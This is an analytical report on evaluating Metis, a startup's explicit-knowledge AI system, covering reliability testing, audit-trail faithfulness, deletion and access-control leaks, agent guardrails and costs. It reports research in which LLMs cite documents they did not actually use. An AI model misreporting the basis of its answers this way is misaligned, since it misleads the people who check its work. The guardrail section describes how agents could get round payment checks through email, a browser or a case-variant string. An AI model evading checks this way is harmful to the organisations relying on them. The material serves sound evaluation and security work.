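| Method | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
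| Amazon's service | 169 of 1,131 (15%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 5.6% |
| Three LLM judges | 366 of 1,131 (32%) | 30 of 558 (5.4%) | 7.6% |

An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99 percent, a figure that a buyer could easily misunderstand. It means that the service wrongly approved an answer in 10 of 1,689 decisions. A service that approved nothing would score 100 percent, so the researchers also report how many correct answers the service approved. In Werner's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, Cook, an Amazon vice president, says the service can verify accuracy "by up to 99%", but about one approval in 18 was wrong in this test. That error rate may still be acceptable to a bank that sends every unapproved answer to a person, though an approval falls far short of proving that the answer is right.

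For one airline's refund policy, several hours of correcting the rules by hand raised the share of correct answers approved from 25 to 45.5 percent and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The test had only 62 questions, and the staff had used some of them while making corrections, so the improvement may look larger than it was. They also found that the policy offered a possible refund after a five-hour delay without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it, an ambiguity no translator could have settled. Cook says two of the field's biggest challenges are translating rules correctly and getting people to agree on what they mean.

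A correct translation can still omit a relevant fact. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who plans to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. If the policy's rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may approve the plan.

### Choosing between translations

A solver can compare several translations of a sentence but can't determine which one the writer meant. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." An LLM might translate this as requiring any valid credential (such as a password-like key), certificates from both sides, or certificates plus a signed permission to make payments. Each version is stricter than the one before. If the company meant the strictest and its software enforces the loosest, the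 software will let in requests that it should block.

Acar and Goldweber's method uses a solver to order the candidates from strict to loose, then uses an LLM to judge only the gaps between neighbouring candidates. For a rule that software will enforce, the search starts with a strict version and loosens it only when the LLM confirms that the extra cases are acceptable. If the LLM wrongly refuses, the rule ends up stricter than necessary, which is inconvenient but safe.

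In a study of 20 Amazon security properties, experts judged every rule chosen this way to be safe. Choosing the most common translation instead gave an unsafe rule in five cases. When the same LLM judged each whole translation without the ordering, the chosen rule was also unsafe in five cases, and the LLM rejected every candidate in another six. But the guarantee holds only if the LLM is right each time it accepts a step. The researchers confirmed three unsafe choices among 152 further statements, and there may be more because they inspected only the cases another LLM flagged.

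When later reasoning will rely on a fact, the system should record no more than the source supports. For example, "patients on drug A had fewer problems than patients on drug B" is a safer entry than "drug A prevents problems". Metis could build that preference into its record, but the entries would then support fewer conclusions.

### Kosmos and the limits of citations

The closest published relative of Metis's design may be Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. Some of its LLM agents analyse the data while others search the literature. They share findings through a structured "world model", which Kosmos uses to choose its next tasks. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, and every statement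 in the final reports cites either the code or a paper.

The company took 102 statements from three reports and asked independent scientists to check them. The scientists could not see the citations, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves. They found 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
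|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent, though the gap between synthesis and data analysis is unlikely to be due to chance. The synthesis test was also the most lenient in one respect, because the scientists had to assume that the background findings were correct and judge only whether the conclusion followed from them. The low score therefore reflects bad inferences and doesn't count any errors in the background findings. Metis's judgment system is supposed to prevent this kind of bad inference.

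The rejected statements show that a claim can be traced back to its data and still be wrong. Kosmos reported a very strong link between certain fats and a substance called carnosine in the brains of mice kept warm. A scientist who repeated the analysis found that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice, and that the real link was weak and could easily be due to chance. In another case, Kosmos found that certain fats made up 31.0 percent of the total in cooled mice and 30.0 percent in warm ones, and inferred that the brain was adapting to the cold. But untreated mice fell in between and were not clearly different from either group, so the evaluator thought the evidence was too weak.

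A typical Kosmos run produces three or four findings of about 25 claims each. At the measured accuracy, 15 to 20 of the run's claims would be false. Mitchener and colleagues write that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, so experts must spend a lot of time on each report. The models behind such systems have improved greatly since 2025, and a repeat of the test would probably give better figures. It would still have to check the statements themselves, because counting citations would have given Kosmos a perfect score.

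### Keeping the record up to date

Entries that were correct when recorded can become wrong later. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* notes that MYCIN's knowledge needed continual updating as journals reported new uses and side effects. For example, doctors came to prefer the antibiotic nafcillin to methicillin after reports linked methicillin to kidney inflammation. Methicillin still worked against staphylococci, so a system that only looked for false entries would have missed the need to change the recommendation.

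Sometimes a fact has to be removed from the record. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, for example. In 1979 Jon Doyle of MIT described a truth maintenance system, a program that automates much of what Hintikka called bracketing. It stores the justifications for each claim. When someone removes a fact, the program withdraws every claim left without a justification, then any claims that lose their last justification as a result.

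One risk is circular support. Suppose a trial showed that drug A protects the kidneys, and the system inferred from this that inflammation causes kidney damage. If it later cited the inflammation claim as evidence that drug A works, the two claims would still justify each other after the trial was retracted. Doyle's program avoids this by counting only support that traces back to something outside the circle.

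Probabilities make the work harder, because a claim can lose part of its support. Suppose the odds that drug A protects the kidneys start at 1 to 1, and each of two independent papers multiplies them by five. The odds reach 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96, just above an acceptance threshold of 0.95. If a journal retracts the first paper, the odds fall to 5 to 1, or 0.83, and the system has to reconsider everything it built on the claim. But if the second paper merely repeated the first one's result, the probability should fall back to 0.5. The system can work this out only if it recorded, when it read the second paper, that the result came from the first.

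A retracted claim can also re-enter the record through later papers that cite it. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider found that only about 5 percent of later citations of retracted biomedical papers mentioned the retraction. A network processing those later papers would take in the claim again, with what looks like new support.

Contradictions need similar care. If one study finds that a drug works and another finds that it doesn't, one may have tested adults and the other children, so both can be right. A record that leaves out whom each finding applies to will show a conflict that doesn't exist. Cyc's builders dealt with this by assigning statements to contexts, though someone still had to choose the right context for each statement. For example, Dracula could be a vampire in fiction while vampires didn't exist in biology.

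### What an explicit error makes possible

Still, Metis's design keeps its main advantage, which is that people can find an explicit error and correct it once. In Amazon's airline example, the policy first refused refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, then made exceptions in a later passage, which the first translation missed. When a test answer promised a refund to a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board, the solver returned the two rules that clashed. A person could then fix the no-refund rule, and every later check would use the corrected version, which editing an LLM's weights can't guarantee.

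Reuse also reduces the work of checking. If a thousand answers depend on one entry, one careful check covers them all, whereas a thousand separately generated LLM answers may each need their own. But a false entry can make a thousand answers wrong before anyone notices. Staff would probably notice a wrong torque setting in a factory within days because the bolts would come loose, while a wrong claim about an obscure protein might stay in the record for years.

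The balance therefore favours Metis most where the record is small, the sources are authoritative and mistakes show up quickly. A manufacturer's repair manuals might yield 5,000 entries, which one person could compare with the originals in about a month. The open-ended science that Graepel talks about would need millions of entries, taken from papers that disagree, and no staff could read them all.

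## Testing the system for reliability and a true audit trail

Once Metis gives outsiders access to its system, testers will mainly need to find out whether it makes fewer mistakes than the best LLM product a customer could already buy, and whether the facts an answer cites are the facts that produced it. If the system made as many mistakes as the LLM, it could still be worth buying if its audit trail passed tests that the LLM's explanations failed. But if an LLM working from the same documents did as well on both counts, the knowledge record would have shown no benefit.

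The tester should fix the questions, scoring and pass marks in advance. Otherwise the tester can choose among accuracy, refusals, confidence and speed after seeing the results, and almost any system will come first on one of them.

### The comparison and the questions

A fair test would compare Metis's system with a current frontier model that has web search, the ability to run code, a proof checker such as Lean, and the same documents that Metis used to fill its record. An LLM on its own is too weak a comparison. Both systems should have the same time limit and the same penalty for wrong answers, announced in advance, since many LLMs otherwise guess.

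People with no tie to the founders should write the questions, keep them unpublished and withhold them from Metis. Similarly, under Annex 22, the draft European rules for AI in drug manufacturing, staff who train a model should not have access to the test data, as QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22* explains.

Most of the questions can be ordinary ones from the buyer's field. Some should have no answer, such as what dose worked for children in a trial that enrolled only adults. Others should come with misleading evidence, such as a retracted paper. The tester could also supply one faulty measurement and then add four reports that repeat it in different words. The added reports should not make the system more certain.

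### Scoring answers, refusals and confidence

A system can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. Suppose Metis's system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong, while the LLM answers 900 and gets 72 wrong. Metis's system has the lower selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong (5 percent against 8). But it has lower coverage, the share of questions answered, and gives 258 fewer right answers.

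A fair comparison of such systems has to match their coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains. Here, the tester would rank the LLM's answers by its stated confidence, keep the top 600 and count the errors among them. With fewer than 30 errors, the LLM would be the more reliable system, and it would have 300 more answers for anyone willing to accept more risk.

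The refusals need checking too. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a second round in which the tester asks for a best guess on every question the system declined. If those guesses are right about as often as its other answers, the system was not declining the questions it was more likely to get wrong. The tester leaves questions with no answer out of this round.

Skill at declining may not carry over from one kind of question to another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate checker to decide which of an LLM's answers to release, a job much like that of Metis's judgment system. On trivia questions similar to its training data, the checker released answers to 31 percent of questions, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter released answers to 20 percent, of which 23 percent were wrong. But on a second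 set of factual questions, the checker scored worse than a system that declined everything. So a good result in biotechnology, where Metis's first testers work, would be weak evidence that the system is reliable for a law firm.

The Brier score measures the quality of the stated confidence:

Brier score = (1/M) × Σ (p − y)²

Here M is the number of answers, p is the system's stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is zero, and a system that always states 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose three systems each answer ten questions and get seven right:

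| System | Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all ten | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% on all ten | (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 | 0.27 |
| C | 90% on eight (seven right), 20% on two (both wrong) | (7 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.10 |

System B is so overconfident that it would do better to state 50 percent every time. System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. System C is slightly miscalibrated, but a reader who ignored its two doubtful answers would face only one error in eight.

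Terven and colleagues caution that a better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration, because the score also improves when a system is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A tester can check calibration separately by grouping answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. If the system gave 100 answers at 90 percent confidence, about 84 to 96 right answers would be consistent with good calibration, allowing for chance.

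### How many answers are enough

Metis may one day report a test in which its system made no mistakes. If the true error rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, the tester needs a run so long that a system with a 1 percent error rate would manage it at most 5 percent of the time:

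0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 answers without an error. Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. Their shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit on the event rate at about 3/n after n cases without an event. So 30 answers without an error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 2,995 error-free cases, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026).

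A single mistake raises the number of answers required from 299 to 473. Good systems would also often fail the 299-answer test, because one with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would make at least one mistake about 78 percent of the time. A longer test, planned to allow a few errors, would be fairer.

Refusals don't count towards the total, so a system that declines 40 percent of questions needs about 500 questions to produce 299 answers. Also, 299 questions about one drug aren't independent evidence about drugs in general. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for it, and the same question applies to errors here. Graders who don't know which system wrote an answer, and who have time to work through it, will find mistakes that a quick reading would miss.

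The head-to-head comparison works best when both systems answer the same questions and the tester reports a range for the difference in their scores, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, only the LLM is wrong on 40 and only Metis is wrong on 20. Metis leads by 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 7. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would be about −3 to 11, so the test would not show which system was better.

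### Editing the facts behind an answer

An LLM can cite a document that supports its answer without having used that document to produce it. For example, it may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that happens to agree. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues tested for this behavior in Command R+, a model trained to cite documents. They copied short phrases from the model's earlier answers into documents that it had marked as relevant but hadn't cited. The model then cited the altered documents for those phrases 57 percent of the time, although the added words gave no supporting context. Newer models may do better, but a reader still can't tell from a citation alone whether the model used the document to produce its answer.

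A tester can check whether the audit trail is true by changing the evidence. Suppose Metis's record gives a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg a day, and half that for patients with kidney disease, so the system sets a limit of 20 mg for one such patient. If the tester changes 40 to 60, the answer should become 30 mg. The tester then restores the original figure and changes the maximum dose of an unrelated drug. The answer should again be 20 mg, with the same trail as before.

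| Edit | Correct response | Failure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a cited fact | The answer changes to match | The answer stays the same | It came from the weights, or from facts missing from the trail |
| Delete a cited fact | The system declines or cites other adequate support | It repeats the answer without such support | As above, or a derived entry still contains the fact |
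| Change an unrelated fact | The answer and trail stay the same | The answer changes | The trail omits an influence, or the answers vary by chance |
| Restore the original fact | The original answer returns | It doesn't return | The earlier edit left traces elsewhere |

According to *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a valid edit changes the meaning of a fact but keeps its type and form, and remains plausible. A maximum dose of 40,000 mg would be a poor edit, because a good system should reject it. The tester also needs to know the right answer after each edit. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a program to recalculate it, which is possible for doses but rarely for a legal opinion. Someone should also check the edits, because about 12 percent of the automatically edited images that researchers reviewed in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring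 Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) had a faulty edit or description.

The test should also use facts that neither system can know from memory. The tester can check this by asking each question without the documents, as *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) does. When an LLM simply made up the questions and documents, at most 11 percent of the questions passed this check. On the rest, the model either already knew the answer or confidently gave one that contradicted the document.

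The tester should run each question several times before editing anything, to see how often the answer changes by chance. If a system changes its answer one time in ten for no reason, five runs after an irrelevant edit have a 41 percent chance of including at least one change.

The deletion test has exposed errors in a structure much like Metis's record. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had an LLM turn 300 cancer abstracts, 61 of them retracted, into a network of facts and summaries. For each item, the LLM listed alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly enough to support it. Choudhary then removed evidence and asked the LLM five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion.

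For narrow claims that two names meant the same thing, the LLM's evidence lists predicted the result 68 percent of the time after one kind of deletion and 85 percent after another. For summaries, the lists were wrong about two thirds of the time, almost always because they indicated that a summary could stay when it should have been removed. The main cause was that one list covered several sentences. When the LLM listed evidence for each sentence separately, accuracy rose to 100 and 88 percent. A buyer should ask how much text each citation in Metis's trail has to support.

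Choudhary's test wrongly passes a claim if the LLM can reproduce it from memory. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, avoided this by also switching off the database of facts. They studied an LLM trained to look facts up in a database and keep few in its weights, which is close to the separation Graepel promises. In 12,228 trials with the database off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11 percent of the time. With the database on, it recovered 0.7 to 13.6 percent of deleted answers from similar entries, depending on the database.

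That is encouraging for Metis, since it shows that a neural network can leave facts out of its weights. But even with nothing deleted, the model gave exactly the right answer only about 33 to 46 percent of the time. Nobody has shown that a system strong enough for PhD-level science can also leave facts out of its weights.

The tester should make the same edits in the LLM's documents. By the earlier formula, 59 edits without a failure would put Metis's failure rate below 5 percent. That would strongly support its central claim if the LLM often ignored the edits, but much less so if the LLM also followed nearly all of them. Repeated failures by Metis's system on questions with little chance variation would show that its answers don't depend on the record as promised.

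### Whether an expert can check the trail

A trail that passes these tests is still of little use if nobody has time to read it. The tester could give one group of experts the system's answers with their trails, and another group the same answers with only their usual reference works. Some answers should contain planted errors, so that the tester can compare how many errors each group catches and how long they take. If a trail has 40 entries that take two minutes each to check, an expert would need 80 minutes to check it, and would save no time if they could work out the answer alone in an hour.

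Making an audit trail more faithful can also make it longer. When Choudhary asked for evidence sentence by sentence, the LLM wrote 857 sentences averaging 7 words, up from 181 averaging 16. Each sentence was easier to check, but there were about twice as many words.

An auditor also needs a record of what the system did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes the evidence for an answer from the full record of how a system ran. If an agent looks up a price and then places an order, the evidence may support the price without showing what triggered the order.

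In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on software that advises health professionals. Such software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a medical device. One is that it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation and so avoid relying primarily on it, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA also recommends disclosing details such as the intended patients, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt.

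The FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. An 80-minute trail might suit a planned operation but not an emergency. The recommended disclosures don't include an editing test, so a product could provide them all and still cite evidence that didn't affect its advice.

Annex 22, the European draft, comes closer to what Metis promises. Under the draft, developers should identify the features of the data that drive a model's decisions, log its confidence and mark an output "undecided" if the confidence is too low, according to QbD Group. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that LLMs meet these requirements poorly, partly because they give their reasons only after producing an output. This could be an opportunity for Metis. But the draft limits critical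 uses to models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input, so a system whose record keeps growing might not qualify.

### Inspecting, editing and restricting the knowledge

Graepel promises that the system's knowledge is open to inspection. A tester could check how much of it is by emptying the record and asking the same questions again. Any answers the system still gives must come from somewhere a user can't inspect. It would be fine if the system could still define a kidney, but it should no longer be able to give drug doses.

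Deletion needs a longer test, because entries derived from deleted material can preserve it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM agent a secret code, let the software copy it into a summary, and then deleted the original message. One direct question recovered the code about two thirds of the time, but never from a matching agent that had not received it. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the message reduced recovery to zero.

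The researchers had a complete list of those summaries, which few real systems would have. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), most work on tracking the sources of an agent's memory produces static logs and doesn't record how one item led to another. After Metis deletes a fact, the tester should therefore ask for it directly, ask again in different words, and ask about conclusions that depend on it. Someone should also read the raw replies. In some of the trials by Saleh and colleagues, the model revealed the code in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise, so the program counted those trials as failures to recover it.

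Access control has to cover the conclusions that can be drawn from entries as well as the entries themselves. Suppose the system hides one employee's salary but lets a user see that a team of five earns £50,000 on average, and that the other four average £45,000. The user can work out that the hidden salary is £70,000. LLMs are good at combining facts like this. When Saleh and colleagues stored the parts of a code separately, with a public rule for combining them, three models reconstructed it between 62 and 99 percent of the time.

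An explicit record may help an attacker, because it puts the facts in a convenient form. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares ordinary document search with systems that first turn documents into networks of facts. The network systems leaked less of the original text but more information about the people, things and relationships in it. In one healthcare test, an attack extracted 72.8 percent of the relationships. Metis's system would pass a test for such leaks if a user barred from certain facts could learn no more from it than from an identical system that never held them.

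### Guardrails for agents

Graepel told Butcher that developers can't give LLM agents reliable guardrails because "the token-based approach just doesn't allow that." That is too sweeping, because a bank's payment software can refuse every transfer above £1,000, whatever an LLM writes. An explicit record could help more with rules that depend on facts, such as "pay only approved suppliers, and only for goods we have received".

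Such a rule can check only what is in the record. Suppose the record lists Acme as an approved supplier and confirms that its goods arrived, but doesn't include Acme's bank details. A fraudster could send a copy of Acme's invoice with a different account number, and the payment would satisfy the rule. A formal proof wouldn't help, because it covers only the facts the system has encoded. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own geometry program.

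A literal rule can be even narrower. Saleh and colleagues tried a filter that stopped an agent from saving a deleted code again, but it matched only the exact string, so the same code with different capitalisation would have got past it.

The rule also works only if every action passes through it, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. An agent that can send email could ask someone in accounts to pay the invoice, and one that can use a web browser could log in to the bank's site. Either way, the money would leave the company even though the rule in the record hadn't changed.

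The tester should try plainly forbidden payments, disguised ones that the record might not identify as forbidden, and routes that avoid the check. The tests should also include legitimate payments, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. Metis should be compared with an LLM agent that has ordinary permission checks at the same points. If Metis stops more of the disguised payments without refusing more legitimate ones, its explicit knowledge has improved the guardrail. If both systems stop only the obvious cases, the protection comes from checks that any agent could have. Even 299 blocked attempts would not show that an attacker's chance of success is below 1 percent, because an attacker who finds one working route can use it every time.

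## Weighing the cost claim, the funding and the competitors

A system that passed all these tests would still have to be worth its price, and Metis would have to survive long enough to support it. The company says its design will save money by letting the system verify a fact once and reuse it. That is plausible at today's prices, but LLMs are getting cheaper so fast that the saving could disappear within a year, except where a person has to vouch for each answer. Metis had announced no funding by early December 2026. Some of its competitors have raised a billion dollars, and others already sell LLMs that work with proof checkers.

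### When a stored fact pays for itself

Butcher reports the cost claim only in outline, and Metis has published no figures, so the prices here are invented. Suppose it costs $20 to verify a fact and enter it in the knowledge record, and $0.10 to look it up each time. An LLM charges $1 to answer the same question afresh. After n uses, the totals are:

stored fact = 20 + 0.10 × n

fresh answers = 1 × n

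Storing a fact and generating a fresh answer each time cost the same after 20 / 0.90, or about 22.2, uses. The stored fact is therefore cheaper from the 23rd use, when it has cost $22.30, against $23 for fresh answers. After 1,000 uses, the totals are $120 and $1,000. But if only three people ask the question, storing the answer costs $17.30 more than answering afresh.

So the saving depends on how often questions recur. The help desk for a popular robot might get the same question 23 times in a week, while a research chemist may never ask one twice. Metis could reply that its system reuses facts, not whole answers, so an old fact can help answer a new question. That is an advantage, but the system has to work out what the facts imply together, which costs more than a lookup. If that reasoning raised the cost of an answer to $0.60, a $20 fact would need 50 uses to break even.

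Reuse is also possible without Metis. Any company can have its staff check an LLM's answers and save the good ones in an ordinary database. A fair comparison with Metis would give the LLM that database.

### How fast the alternative gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates how quickly the price of a fresh answer is falling. Roodman and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

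At that rate the $1 answer would cost about $0.08 after a year. If Metis's own costs stood still, its $0.10 lookup would by then be the more expensive option. Its tenfold lead would last about 11 months:

months = 12 × log 10 / log 13 ≈ 10.8

The falling price also makes it harder to recover the $20. Each use saves $0.90 at first, then less every month, and nothing after month 11. A fact used at a steady rate would need about 69 uses in those 11 months to break even, or between six and seven a month, so five a month would never be enough.

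The cost falls fastest for customers who need the newest level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows how long Metis's lead would last if each rate held steady.

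| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Time until a $1 answer costs $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, for a newly reached level of performance | About 6 months |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | About 11 months |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, low end | About 17 months |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, for a level two years old | About 18 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, Metis has only a year and a half. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that even hard questions, on which a model reasons at length every time, may not stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly.

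One of Roodman and Bye's examples concerns the kind of question Metis says its prototype can handle. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. At that price, 250 answers cost as much as one of the invented lookups. A quarter of those answers would be wrong, and the price excludes the cost of identifying them.

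Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. In a comment on their article, a reader named Nils Lehr suggested that prices may have fallen partly because investors are letting AI companies sell at a loss. If those companies later had to make a profit, prices might fall more slowly or even rise, and Metis's lead would last longer.

Metis's costs would fall too, because it also uses neural networks and could switch to cheaper ones each year. If its lookups also became 13 times cheaper, they would still cost a tenth as much as fresh answers, but each use would save only about $0.07. If verification still cost $20, a new fact would need 289 uses to pay for itself. That number would return to 23 only if verification became 13 times cheaper as well, which is unlikely if most of the $20 pays for a person's time. A buyer should therefore ask Metis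 what verification costs and who does it, since this matters much more than the price of a lookup.

### When reuse would still win

The case for reuse is much stronger when someone has to certify the answers. Suppose a drug company pays an expert $20 to approve each fact it relies on. Using one approved fact twice costs $20.20, while getting two fresh answers and having each approved costs $42. The fresh answers would still cost $40 if the LLM were free, so the fall in LLM prices hardly matters.

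Another reader of Roodman and Bye, who signs as Mira, similarly argues that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking and a person's signature. Mira expects that total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

The saving requires the company, and perhaps its regulator, to accept a single approval of a fact as covering every answer that uses it. A maximum dose of 40 mg may be certified once, but someone still has to apply it to a patient with kidney disease. If a pharmacist must sign off on each of those answers, most of the saving is gone. Facts also go out of date, and an entry that needs a new $20 check every six months has to save at least $20 in that time to break even.

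Expensive experiments are another reason to keep a record. If a laboratory has spent $50,000 measuring how a drug affects a protein, nobody wants to repeat the work, and an LLM can't replace the measurement with more reasoning. But an LLM can look up the result in a database, so the cost of the experiment doesn't justify buying Metis's system in particular. Metis could add more by choosing which experiments to run. If its system made one $50,000 test unnecessary, the savings would pay for verifying 2,500 facts at $20 each.

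### AlexNot and the price of explicit reasoning

Some outside evidence suggests that explicit reasoning can be very cheap. AlexNot, the program without a neural network, scored 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 a task, the price of about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Case and Danger rate that score on a par with the three best contest entries of 2025 and put AlexNot's cost at less than a five-thousandth of theirs, although the contest entries ran on private tasks.

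Frontier models score much higher than AlexNot but also cost much more to run. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent in February 2026 at a cost of $13.62 per task. That is about six times AlexNot's score, at nearly 400,000 times the cost per task.

Someone could try AlexNot first and send only its failures to the expensive model. On similar tasks, that would cut the average cost by 13 percent, from $13.62 to about $11.80, but only if AlexNot could identify which of its answers were right. The saving is small because AlexNot can't solve most of the tasks.

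AlexNot is also weak evidence for Metis's own cost claim, which depends on reuse. Every ARC task has a different hidden rule, so a solution to one can't simply be looked up for the next. Each task also comes with worked examples, which AlexNot can use to test a possible rule with very little computation, whereas Metis would have to check claims against papers and experiments. Case and Danger call their program a proof of concept and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

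### Metis's fundraising

When Metis launched, Butcher wrote that Graepel was apparently raising a big round from venture capitalists. As of early December 2026, no amount, investor or closing date seems to be public. Rounds often take months and companies choose when to announce them, so seven weeks without news isn't a bad sign.

News of a funding round may appear first on the public register, because a British company has to tell Companies House about new shares within a month of issuing them. A round raised through a foreign parent company wouldn't appear there.

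Metis has only 12 people, but filling the knowledge record could be expensive. Five million entries at the invented price of $20 each would cost $100m, and Metis would have to spend much of that before the record was useful enough to sell. If neural networks did nearly all the checking, for $1 an entry, the total would be $5m, but more false entries would probably get through. An investor should ask which of these budgets the funding round is meant to cover.

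Customers worry instead that a young company may run out of money. The design offers some protection, because knowledge in a readable record can be moved to another supplier's system. A customer could insist on the right to export it, with the sources and the links between entries. This should make investors a little nervous, because it also makes it easier for customers to leave.

Investors have lately been generous to people with Graepel's background. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes a wave of prominent researchers leaving Google DeepMind for rivals and startups, which has fed a perception that the lab is struggling. Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive in the summer of 2026 to become chairman, according to Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. The departures should help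 Metis hire and meet investors, but they also mean it competes with many other companies run by DeepMind veterans.

A large funding round would be only weak evidence that the method works. An investor who expects to get back 20 times the investment if a company succeeds will break even, on average, with a 5 percent chance of success. A customer who needs a reliable product next year should want much better odds.

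### Ineffable Intelligence

The most interesting comparison is with Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's London company. Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, also starts from AlphaGo but has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from it.

Ineffable has already raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, a startup's first large investment. The round closed in April 2026 and valued the company at $5.1 billion, including the new money. Cooley, the law firm that advised Ineffable, describes it as Europe's largest seed round ever (*Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round. Nvidia, Google and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund also took part (SiliconANGLE, *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’*, 2026).

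Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable chose Google Cloud in June to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Google and Nvidia are therefore suppliers as well as investors, so some of the money they invested is likely to come back to them. Kahn reports that by September Ineffable had added six people it calls cofounders. Four came from Google DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

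Silver wants to build a "superlearner", a system that gets all its knowledge from its own experience. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write for Sequoia that it will use reinforcement learning and no pretraining. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company "anti-LLM", a label that would suit Metis too.

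Ineffable's backers describe the progress from AlphaGo to its successors as a steady removal of human knowledge. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) treats AlphaGo's famous move as proof that a system can produce knowledge its makers didn't have. Metis's founders cite the same move as proof of the value of search and evaluation. One move can't settle which of them is right, but AlphaGo's successors fit Silver's account better because they started with less and less human knowledge.

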